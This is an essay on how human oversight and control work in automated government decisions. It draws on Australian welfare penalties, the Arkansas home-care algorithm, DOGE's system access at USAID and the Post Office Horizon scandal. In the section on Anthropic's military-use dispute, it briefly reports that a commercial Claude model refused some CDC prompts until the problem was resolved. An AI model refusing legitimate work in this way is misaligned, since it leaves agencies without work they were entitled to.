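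Section 42AF(2) remains on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), now DEWR's Secretary, expects it to resume in the first quarter of 2027. Duggan says the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process and to the proper use of discretion where the law requires it.

In October 2026, DEWR began inviting affected people to claim compensation. It has also consulted on a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers who deal with automated services. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to make this framework, but it is still a draft more than four years later. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, covered the remedies and the private employment providers whose entries start many of the penalties.

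### Assessors who cannot change the result

In aged care and disability support, the lack of an override appears to be deliberate, unlike in the cancellation cases, where nobody had decided to deny officers a choice.

In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper based on media reports, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of the Australian Parliament, describes how aged care support is decided. An assessor examines the person and enters the findings into a program, which determines the level of support. Chaney says that neither assessors nor reviewers can override the result. A reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the information again, and a review may take up to 90 days. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, was expected to adopt a similar process. In the NDIS, she says, even the Administrative Review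 Tribunal, which normally reconsiders government decisions afresh, could only send the person back for another assessment.

Chaney's statement a month later is slightly weaker. *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (Chaney, 2026) refers to "little capacity for humans to override", so they may have some. (Robodebt was an unlawful automated scheme that calculated welfare debts.) The difference matters to an assessor with an unusual case, so her account is better evidence of the dispute than of assessors' exact powers.

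If she is right about the tribunal, the limit on appeals is the most serious part. Another assessment can correct a wrong fact, such as a missed diagnosis, but if the formula gives too little weight to a rare condition, applying it again will produce the same answer.

The official case for calculated budgets is that they are more consistent. *Working together to deliver the NDIS* (2023), the final report of a government-commissioned review, recommended new needs assessments that would set budgets more consistently. Under the older approach, two people with similar needs could receive quite different amounts depending on who planned their support and how well they argued their case. Allowing officials to override the calculated budget would bring back some of that variation, probably to the benefit of people with confident families and good advocates.

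Whether an official has lost control also depends on what kind of rule prevents the change. Parliament amended the NDIS Act in 2024 so that the minister can set the method for calculating a budget in a legislative instrument, which has the force of law. If the instrument fixes the calculation completely, an official who cannot depart from the result has not lost any power that the law gave them. The minister chose the method, in a public document that Parliament can examine.

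The situation would be different if the Act or the instrument left the official some judgment and only the software or a staff manual took it away. That would be the section 42AF(2) problem again, except that somebody would have caused it deliberately. Chaney's description does not distinguish these possibilities, and neither does much of the public argument about "human override". For any calculated support package, it would help to know which document forbids the change and who had the power to make that document.

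### Do officials notice when the computer is wrong?

Nearly 85% of the 761 people who responded to Chaney's survey of her electorate wanted human oversight of every automated decision, though they may not represent the wider public. But oversight improves outcomes only if the official sometimes overrides the computer's result, and does so in the right cases.

"Automation bias" means relying on a computer's advice despite warning signs from elsewhere, and "selective adherence" means following that advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they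 followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment used civil servants, who showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the timing mattered. A scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families claiming childcare benefits had recently broken, and officials who had just seen it were probably on their guard.

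These results are more reassuring about algorithms than about officials. The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so someone who defers to both without much thought would show no automation bias by that measure but would still be a poor check on a benefits system.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override the system. The participants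 were not public officials, and a delegate with a statutory duty might take more care. Still, the participants were working in their own field, and having the final say did not make them notice the discrimination.

By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff at a public child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the computed risk score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff saw the score when deciding which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong.

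The most likely explanation is that the hotline staff knew things the score did not reflect. They had the details of the report, so they could notice when a score seemed wrong. The European participants had a file and a recommendation, and discrimination is hard to see in one file at a time. If so, an official's ability to catch errors depends heavily on having information about the case from outside the system. The delegate who sees only a proposed rate for the woman with the three-week payslip has almost nothing to compare it with.

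### The case against overrides

Even an attentive official can make the result worse by overriding the system. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic details.

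A benefits agency that let every officer override the software freely might get similar results, with many bad overrides and a few excellent ones. It would also bring back the differences between offices that the software had removed.

But removing the human isn't clearly better. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, D. James Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score alone would have made them less accurate. The two bail studies used different courts, tools and methods, but together they suggest that the value of an override depends a great deal on who makes it and what they know.

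Bail is also an imperfect comparison, since both studies judge decisions by how well they predict what a defendant will do. Section 42AF(2) requires a judgement about whether cancelling a payment is the appropriate response to a person's failure, and no later event can prove that judgement right or wrong. An agency can still measure whether officers treat similar people alike. Where an Act requires someone to exercise discretion, evidence that officials use it badly is a reason for Parliament to change the Act, but it does not entitle a department to leave the step out of the software.

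Officials may also find ways around a ban on overrides. In Colorado, eligibility workers who could not correct the benefits system entered fictitious data to get the result they thought right. An aged-care assessor who cannot change the computed package still enters the findings that produce it, and will probably learn which answers raise the level of support. An open override leaves a record of who made it and why, whereas a deliberately inaccurate answer on an assessment form leaves no such record and corrupts the data the agency would need to find out whether its formula works.

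This suggests that agencies should allow overrides but make them visible. The officer would give a reason, a second person would approve larger changes, and the agency would count how often officers depart from each rule. If many officers reject the same result for the same reason, the rule is probably wrong, and correcting it also helps people whose officers didn't notice the error. If one officer makes most of the departures, that officer may be the problem. This approach takes staff time, and requiring a second approval could discourage good overrides as well as bad, though the Allegheny staff seem to have managed.

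When DEWR starts using section 42AF(2) again, it could satisfy the wording of the amendment by adding one more box for the officer to tick. The useful figure will be how often an officer finds no reasonable excuse but still decides not to cancel, which the system made impossible between April 2022 and July 2024. If that figure stays at or near zero once officers have the choice, either almost every cancellation is appropriate or officers are approving whatever appears on the screen. DEWR would need to read the files to find out which.

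## How much control stays with the company that supplies the system?

DEWR owned the software that cancelled payments, so its staff could read the code and order a fix. An agency that buys a system may be unable to do either. Senator Gary Peters told a 2023 hearing that US federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024). Experts think the share is higher in state and local government, which has fewer people who could build such tools.

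An agency keeps its statutory power after it buys a system. How much of the system it can check or change depends on the contract and on whose computers run the software.

### What a supplier can keep after the sale

| What the supplier keeps | What the agency may be unable to check | What the agency may be unable to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy over the method | Which facts count, and how heavily | The weight of any fact |
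| Sole ability to change the code | Whether a correction has side effects | A wrong rule, until the supplier agrees to fix it |
| Hosting on its own computers | Which version produced a past result | The timing of an update |
| Retraining of a machine-learned model | Why the same person now gets a different result | A single faulty pattern, since there is no written rule to edit |
| Contract terms that limit use | How strictly the supplier will read them | The purposes it may use the system for, without a breach |

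Suppose the payslip system's 14-day default is wrong and only the supplier can edit the system. The secretary can tell staff to stop using it, but cannot make the supplier's programmer change the default unless the contract gives the agency that right. Until the supplier acts, the agency must either pay wrong rates or work out claims by hand. Colorado's own employees wrote its decision tables, so the state could in principle correct a rule without asking its supplier, but it used that control badly and made corrections slowly.

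With a hosted service, the agency sends a claimant's details to the supplier's computers and gets a result back. The supplier may replace the software overnight. If the claimant later challenges the result in court, the agency may be unable to rerun the calculation because the old version is gone. Some suppliers can also access live records, as Fujitsu could in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

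An update to a machine-learned model is harder to notice than a change to a rule. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10,000 claims a month for fraud risk, and staff hold the payment on any claim that scores above 0.7. At first, 500 claims a month score above 0.7, but after the supplier retrains the model on newer data, 800 do. Staff then hold 300 more payments a month, although no official decided to be stricter.

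A monthly count of flagged claims would catch a change in the total, but it would miss an update that still flags 500 claims while replacing 200 of the people. Both versions might be equally accurate overall, and the 200 newly flagged people could not point to any rule that had changed. To find them, the agency would have to run both versions on the same claims before switching and review everyone whose result differed. It can do this only if the supplier provides both versions and waits for the agency's answer.

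Courts have been fairly tolerant of suppliers' secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, which rated him high on all three of its risk measures. Loomis could check the answers that went into the scores, but the developer kept the calculation as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this did not violate his right to due process. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the decision was 7–0 and came with "limitations and cautions". The score must not determine the sentence, and judges must receive a written warning that the developer has withheld the method. Judges therefore know that nobody in the courtroom can check the score, but they get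 no guidance from the warning on how much to discount it.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas Medicaid pays for attendants who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess each person and set the hours of help using their own judgement. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, RUGs worked together with ArPath, an assessment tool the department had previously used only to decide who was eligible. A nurse still asked the questions, but the software then sorted the person into a group based on the answers, and the group determined the hours.

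Seven people in the programme sued in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

Litigation over the cuts also revealed errors in the software. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that an outside company had turned the method into code and had mistakenly used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. A separate error in coding cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A nurse could record either condition correctly and see no sign that the software was mishandling it.

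The state case was about how the department had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas law requires an agency to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. The claimants argued that the department's notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In Ledgerwood (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department, because the claimants were likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, issued the final ruling on 14 May 2018. He found the notice inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018) reports. About 8,800 people were in the programme by then.

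The department asked the legislature for an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. A week later Griffen again ordered it to stop, and he eventually held it in contempt. Meanwhile, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it could not return to the old method because the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Legislators then reviewed a permanent rule. The chairman of one subcommittee declared it approved while saying that RUGs was "not the system we want", the Democrat-Gazette reported. In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, saying that the department seemed to have used the legislature to get around Griffen's ruling, according to the Democrat-Gazette.

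The claimants established that an algorithm which sets people's care hours is a rule, and that the state must adopt it openly. Their victory was procedural, because the department could adopt the same algorithm again with better notice. Better notice would not have exposed the coding errors either, since an accurate public description of RUGs would not have included the fact that the company's software departed from it. To find the errors, someone had to compare the software's results with the method.

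Federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, so the state could not simply abandon the software and rely on nurses' judgment. The state was therefore constrained by the federal government as well as by the supplier.

### Is buying a system a way of making policy?

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency leaves policy choices to the supplier when it buys a machine-learned system the way it buys office equipment. Whoever designs the system must choose its goal, the kinds of error it will tolerate and how certain it must be before it flags someone. The supplier then makes these choices with no public participation and no record of reasons. American courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", which broadly means that the agency cannot show how it reasoned its way to the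 result. An agency can hardly show its reasoning for choices it did not know it was making.

*Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, uses COMPAS as an example of a tool for which the vendor seems to have decided how to treat gender. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a tool that ignores gender will tend to overstate women's risk, while one that includes it will give a man and a woman with the same record different scores. Either choice is defensible, and a legislature or court might reasonably want to make it, but there was little sign that the state had considered the matter. In Loomis, the two sides could not agree on how the tool used gender.

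Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring in their own technical experts, open the important choices to public comment, and buy systems that display those choices and let officials adjust them. Existing purchasing practices make that difficult. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that practices based on decades-old laws largely determined which AI the cities bought and who had power over it.

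An obvious objection is that agencies buy too much software to hold a public consultation on every product. The case for consultation is much more persuasive for a tool that sets care hours than for one that sorts email. Consultation can also achieve very little. Arkansas legislators heard from disabled people who had lost hours, agreed with much of what they said, and cleared the rule anyway. Still, everyone then knew which officials had approved the system, whereas no one could say which officials had approved the use of gender in COMPAS.

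### Can a company hold public power?

In American constitutional law, the private non-delegation doctrine bars the government from giving its power to private parties. A private body may help an agency, but only as its subordinate.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in FCC v Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies must pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund that subsidises communications services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed a private company to run the fund and work out the figures behind that percentage. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down, partly because of the company's role. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (Justice Elena Kagan, quoted in Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means*). The FCC can review and revise the figures before they take effect,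 so the agency still makes the final decision (Venable, 2025).

The FCC's rules also forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear provisions. A software supplier would struggle to follow those rules, because a programmer who decides that income counts when a worker receives it has interpreted an unclear provision, even if the contract forbids it.

Even so, the doctrine probably does little to help claimants. The test is whether the agency has the legal power to revise the company's work, and under the FCC's rules the figures take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. An official with the power to reject a supplier's result but no way to tell when it is wrong might well pass the same test. The Court did not have to consider that situation, because the company in Consumers' Research follows public regulations and the FCC can check its figures.

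Limits in other countries leave a similar gap. Britain's Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise contractors to perform some statutory functions, but generally not those that affect a person's liberty or involve entry and search. The Act controls formal grants of power, which software suppliers usually don't have. In Australia, a statute once barred a public authority from consenting to bulk wheat exports without a private company's approval. In Neat Domestic Trading v AWB (2003), a majority of the High Court held that courts could not review the company's refusals as they would government decisions. European data protection law, however, can apply beyond the formal decision-maker, as it did to a private credit score in the SCHUFA judgment.

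### Anthropic's limits on military use

In a 2026 dispute, a government department made the opposite complaint, that its supplier wanted too much control. The AI company Anthropic provided its Claude models to American defence agencies on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In early 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, which shut it out of military contracts.

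The department argued that the government decides how to conduct lawful military operations, and that no company should have a veto. It feared that a restricted model might fail in the middle of an operation. A senior official also said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court.

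Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company accepted that military decisions belong to the department, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A new model replaced an old one only after the department and its cloud providers had tested it. By contrast, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. An agency cannot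 choose to ignore a refusal built into the product, as it can choose to break a contract and face the consequences.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the second statute. The majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system under the statute without a hostile motive, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,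 reading the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

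Anthropic's terms restricted what the department could do with Claude but took away none of its legal powers. Both sides in California accepted that the department could choose another supplier. That freedom is less useful when a system is hard to replace, and the department allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude. Still, the department knew about both limits and could argue over them or stop using Claude. Arkansas had no such choice about the diabetes error because it did not know the error existed.

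## Who can trigger or block a decision through access to the system?

Anthropic could not access the department's systems after it had delivered a model. Many other people have access to government systems because they enter data, repair records or release money. That access can let them do much more than the law authorizes them to decide.

The law gives the power to decide to an office, but permission to use a system is attached to a user account. When someone presses "approve", the software checks the account's permissions but does not normally check whether that person holds a valid delegation that day.

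Suppose an officer moves from the claims branch to the training branch on a Monday. Her delegation belonged to her old position, so it ends that day. If nobody changes her account, she can still approve a claim on Tuesday and the system will pay it. Her replacement has the legal power from Monday but may wait a week for a login.

Broad access can be proper. A database administrator must be able to repair a corrupted record, which does not require the power to decide claims. The access becomes a problem when a repair changes what somebody receives.

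### Four ways to change the outcome

The woman with the three-week payslip could lose money through any of these uses of access, all invented:

| Use of access | Example | Why the delegate may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a fact that sets off an automatic result | A clerk records a missed appointment, and the program suspends her payment | The entry looks like ordinary data |
| Editing a stored record | A support engineer changes the dates on last month's payslip | The file shows only the new dates |
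| Changing a rule or starting a batch run | An IT officer recalculates 40,000 claims under a rule that nobody has approved | Nobody opens the individual claims |
| Withholding an approved payment | A payments officer takes her name off tonight's payment list | Her file still says that she is entitled to the money |

Running a batch with an unapproved rule does the most damage in the shortest time. If the rule costs each of 40,000 claimants $12, one command takes $480,000 from them overnight. Withholding an approved payment is the hardest to challenge, because the claimant has no refusal to appeal against.

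### Employment providers and automatic suspensions

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework depends on entries by employment providers, the outside organisations that DEWR pays to help people find work. In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on how providers use that position. DEWR's Secretary has also delegated some statutory powers to providers.

| Step | Who may take it | Can the job seeker have it reviewed? |
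|---|---|---|
| Set or vary the job plan | Provider | Yes, by Services Australia and then the tribunal |
| Decide whether there was a valid reason for a failure, and record a demerit | Provider | No; the person can only go back to the provider or to DEWR |
| Suspend the payment | Provider | Yes, by Services Australia and then the tribunal |
| Assess, after five demerits, whether the person can meet the requirements | Services Australia | No |
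| Decide whether there was a reasonable excuse, and reduce or cancel the payment | Services Australia | Yes |

A provider may suspend a payment but has no authority to reduce or cancel one. Its entries in the system still strongly influence whose payments reach the point of reduction or cancellation. All 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled under section 42AF(2) were with a provider at the time.

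The suspension can be automatic. Most job seekers have five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before their payment stops. In the Penalty Zone, payment stops as soon as the provider records a failure. The consultant has the legal power to suspend payment, but the process requires a judgement only about the failure.

Services Australia later investigates failures in the Penalty Zone. Between April 2022 and early July 2024, it investigated 18,170 of them and rejected 27% after speaking to the job seeker. In those cases, about 4,900 in all, payments had already stopped. Medical conditions accounted for 21% of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement for another 21%. In 7% there had been no failure, for instance because the person had attended on time.

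DEWR removed between 17% and 19% of the failures it reviewed in desktop checks, depending on how close the person was to a penalty. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans.

Providers were not necessarily careless in every overturned case. About 60% of the people found unable to meet their requirements had disclosed something new, and a consultant cannot take account of an illness that nobody has mentioned. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman also found the providers' notes minimal and generic, and pointed out that people do not know whether the provider wrote down what they said. Some illnesses treated as newly disclosed may therefore have been mentioned to the provider before.

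In 2023–24 providers issued 1,373,295 payment suspensions to 734,220 people, while Services Australia imposed financial penalties on 6,895 people. More than 100 people had a payment suspended for each person penalised. A suspension is much less serious than a cancellation because the person may later be paid in full, but their rent may fall due in the meantime.

Services Australia's computer compares the date of each entry with other events on the person's record, such as an exemption, and rejects entries that conflict with them. It would reject a demerit for someone who was officially exempt that week, but not one for someone who was in hospital and had told nobody.

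DEWR first told the investigators that it had an app to flag suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits or an appointment that a provider entered after the fact to apply a demerit. It later said the app was not finished.

The providers' notes may also have affected compensation for the cancellations. DEWR searched its IT systems and recommended payment for 603 of the 964 people without asking them for anything. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and only 54 did. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people in total. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unfair to make people reconstruct events from up to three years earlier because of the agencies' mistake.

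### DOGE and the foreign-aid payments

On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order to modernise federal technology and cut spending. The order required agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and systems. It did not give DOGE's staff the authority to decide what an agency pays.

*J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, concerned the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. According to the record, DOGE staff asked on 24 January for access to the Treasury's payment systems so that they could freeze USAID's money. The acting Treasury Secretary warned that there might be no legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified, but the DOGE staff eventually got access.

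Three days later a DOGE team arrived at USAID and received "root access", the highest level, and the ability to read, send and delete email from every employee's account. On 30 January the team reportedly demanded that USAID's senior managers lose the ability to authorise payments, which would leave only the team able to do so.

The President had already ordered a 90-day pause on new foreign-aid spending, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio could exempt programmes from it. Much of the money therefore stopped on the orders of people who could at least claim the authority to give them. A more troubling allegation, from a press account in the court record, is that DOGE staff "would veto" some payments for programmes Rubio wanted to continue, and that the money did not go out because the staff controlled the payment system.

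A single press account is weak evidence for that claim, but there was better evidence that DOGE controlled the system. At a hearing, the government's lawyers could not identify any USAID official unconnected to DOGE who could use the agency's computers to help the plaintiffs. One plaintiff, an employee in a dangerous part of Central America, could not get the agency to pay the electricity bill to keep their security cameras running.

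Evidence was a problem in the Treasury litigation too. *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (Moore, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, reports that a federal judge dismissed a leading case about the Treasury's payments in September 2026. DOGE was ending, and there was no evidence that it had withheld payments. Access to a payment system makes it possible to block money, but a court will usually want evidence that someone did so.

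### Actual power without an appointment

The plaintiffs in Does v Musk were 26 current and former USAID employees and contractors. They relied on the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, which sets out how people become "officers of the United States". The most senior officers need the Senate's approval. A person is an officer if they exercise significant authority under federal law and hold a continuing position.

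Elon Musk was the public face of DOGE, but the White House said he was only a senior adviser to the President with no power to make government decisions. The plaintiffs agreed that he had no legal power to make such decisions but argued that he made them anyway.

On 18 March 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. He accepted that authorised officials had probably approved most of the disputed actions, including the decisions to place thousands of staff on leave. Such approval normally cures a lack of authority, even if it comes afterwards. But the government produced no order from a USAID official to close the headquarters permanently or to take down the website. Only Musk and the DOGE team were linked to those decisions.

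The government argued that someone with no formal authority cannot breach the Appointments Clause. Chuang replied that this would allow "an end-run around the Appointments Clause", because a President could give the real decisions to advisers without the Senate ever having a say. He ordered DOGE to restore staff access to USAID's systems and to take no further action there without a USAID official's authorisation.

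The order was in force for only a week before a federal appeals court paused it temporarily on 25 March. On 28 March the court suspended it while the government appealed. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum (2025), in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk*, accepted that Musk was involved, but found no evidence that he had directed the two decisions without an authorised official's approval. Quattlebaum did not accept social media posts in which Musk took credit as proof that he had. He also thought Chuang's order was contradictory, because it told people with no authority over USAID to run parts of it.

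Judge Roger Gregory agreed with suspending the order but not with that view of Musk's role. He thought the record strongly suggested that the administration had bypassed the Appointments Clause, according to People For the American Way's *Trump Judge Lets Musk Resume Dismantling Foreign Aid Agency*.

Chuang and Quattlebaum disagreed mainly about what to infer from a missing document. Chuang expected the government to show who had authorised the closure, and drew a conclusion when it could not, whereas Quattlebaum expected the plaintiffs to show that nobody had authorised it. His approach follows the ordinary rule that a plaintiff must justify an emergency order, but it gives an agency an advantage if it keeps no record of who made a decision.

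In August 2025 Chuang refused to dismiss most of the claims and let the plaintiffs represent USAID's workforce as a class, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, DOGE Will Face Class Action Claims in USAID Suit* reports that one question for the whole class is whether Musk was DOGE's de facto administrator. In February 2026 Chuang allowed the plaintiffs to question Musk and two former USAID officials under oath. He said the government had effectively acknowledged that the orders were "given orally, with no documentary record".

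In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit voted two to one in *In re Musk* to block the plaintiffs from questioning Musk. The majority said they should first try other methods, such as questioning lower-ranking officials, but left open whether they could question him later. Gregory dissented because the plaintiffs had already questioned four witnesses and obtained more than 2,500 pages without learning who closed the headquarters. More than a year after the closure, the courts still had not settled who closed it.

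Other judges have also looked past job titles. In May 2025 Judge Tanya Chutkan (2025) refused to dismiss similar claims by a group of states against Musk and DOGE, though she dismissed the claim against the President. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia went further and granted judgment against Kari Lake, a political appointee who had been running the US Agency for Global Media. It held that she could not serve as the agency's acting chief executive in law or in fact. The court treated the work a person actually does as more important than their title, though the case did not concern computer access.

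The reasoning would help few benefit claimants. A payments clerk who takes one name off a list does not exercise the "significant authority" of an officer, so a claimant would have to rely on ordinary administrative law. The rule on later approval also weakens the protection. Trump said that an official might not want to act, but Musk's people would press him and "all of a sudden, he's signing". If that signature is enough, a person with access to the system can act first and get approval afterwards.

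### Living people in the death records

In April 2025, The New York Times reported that the Social Security Administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its death records. The government had revoked their temporary permission to stay in the country and hoped that losing access to jobs and banking would push them to leave. The White House said the immigrants had criminal records or links to terrorism.

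This edit to a stored record had effects far beyond the agency that made it, because banks and government bodies use the Social Security death records to close accounts and stop payments. None of them has to decide that an immigrant should lose a bank account. Their systems treat the person as dead, and the person then has to prove that they are alive.

This case differs from USAID because the agency's acting head, who had authority over the records, approved the plan. According to The New York Times, a DOGE engineer sent him the first list of names. But authority to maintain death records is authority to record deaths, and these people were alive. To bar them from work or benefits, the government needed to use a power to do so, with whatever notice and appeal rights the law attaches to it.

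The Washington Post reported that a senior technology official at the agency objected to the plan, and that security guards then removed him from his office.

### Fujitsu and the Post Office branch accounts

British subpostmasters, who run Post Office branches as their own businesses, kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and supported. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

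The Post Office, a state-owned company, acted as a creditor and a private prosecutor rather than making statutory decisions as a minister does. But its claims depended on the accounts being the subpostmaster's own record, and Fujitsu's access undermined that.

For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts, and it repeated the denial in 2015 in response to a BBC Panorama programme. But in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court, in Bates v Post Office (No 6), that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the version of Horizon that branches used until about 2010, staff could also insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about this, and a Fujitsu manager who had disputed it later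 accepted that it was possible.

Remote access meant that an entry in a subpostmaster's name did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it. Until July 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful accounts showed when someone had logged on and off but not what they had done in between, so neither a subpostmaster nor Fujitsu could have used those logs to show whether anyone had interfered. Fraser did not find that remote access caused most of the shortfalls, and software faults were a separate and serious cause.

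In the first volume of his public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. The inquiry also heard that in 2014, a year before the denial to the BBC, Deloitte had warned the Post Office that people with high-level access could alter branch records.

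### Safeguards, and where they failed

The usual controls on access are well known, and none of them requires advanced technology.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Roles matched to delegations | An account can approve only what its holder has the legal power to approve | USAID gave its highest access to a team that, on the government's own account, could not direct its spending |
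| Two-person approval | Someone else confirms a change before it takes effect | In the Penalty Zone, Services Australia checks the failure after the payment has stopped; Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's consent |
| Separated duties | Nobody both authorises payments and controls the system that sends them | The DOGE team had control of USAID's systems and reportedly sought to be its only payment authorisers |
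| Tamper-evident logs | Every use of access leaves a record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Horizon's logs omitted what powerful users did |
| Prompt removal of access | Access ends when the job or the authority ends | USAID staff lost their accounts, some while they still had work to do, and the DOGE team kept its access |

Matching roles to delegations is mostly clerical work. An agency keeps a register of who may make which decision, and its IT staff keep a list of what each account can do. Someone has to compare the two regularly and whenever a person changes jobs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), recommends that a law authorising automated decisions name a position with ultimate responsibility, such as the department's secretary, which gives the register a starting point. The guide also says that hiring an outside company to build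 a system does not relieve the agency of its responsibilities.

The comparison would not have solved the provider problem, because providers already had the power to suspend. Requiring an extra approval for each of the 1.37 million suspensions would take about 114,000 hours a year at five minutes each, the work of perhaps 70 full-time staff. It might not achieve much, since officers learned of the most common excuses by speaking to the job seeker, and a second person looking at the same sparse notes would have missed them.

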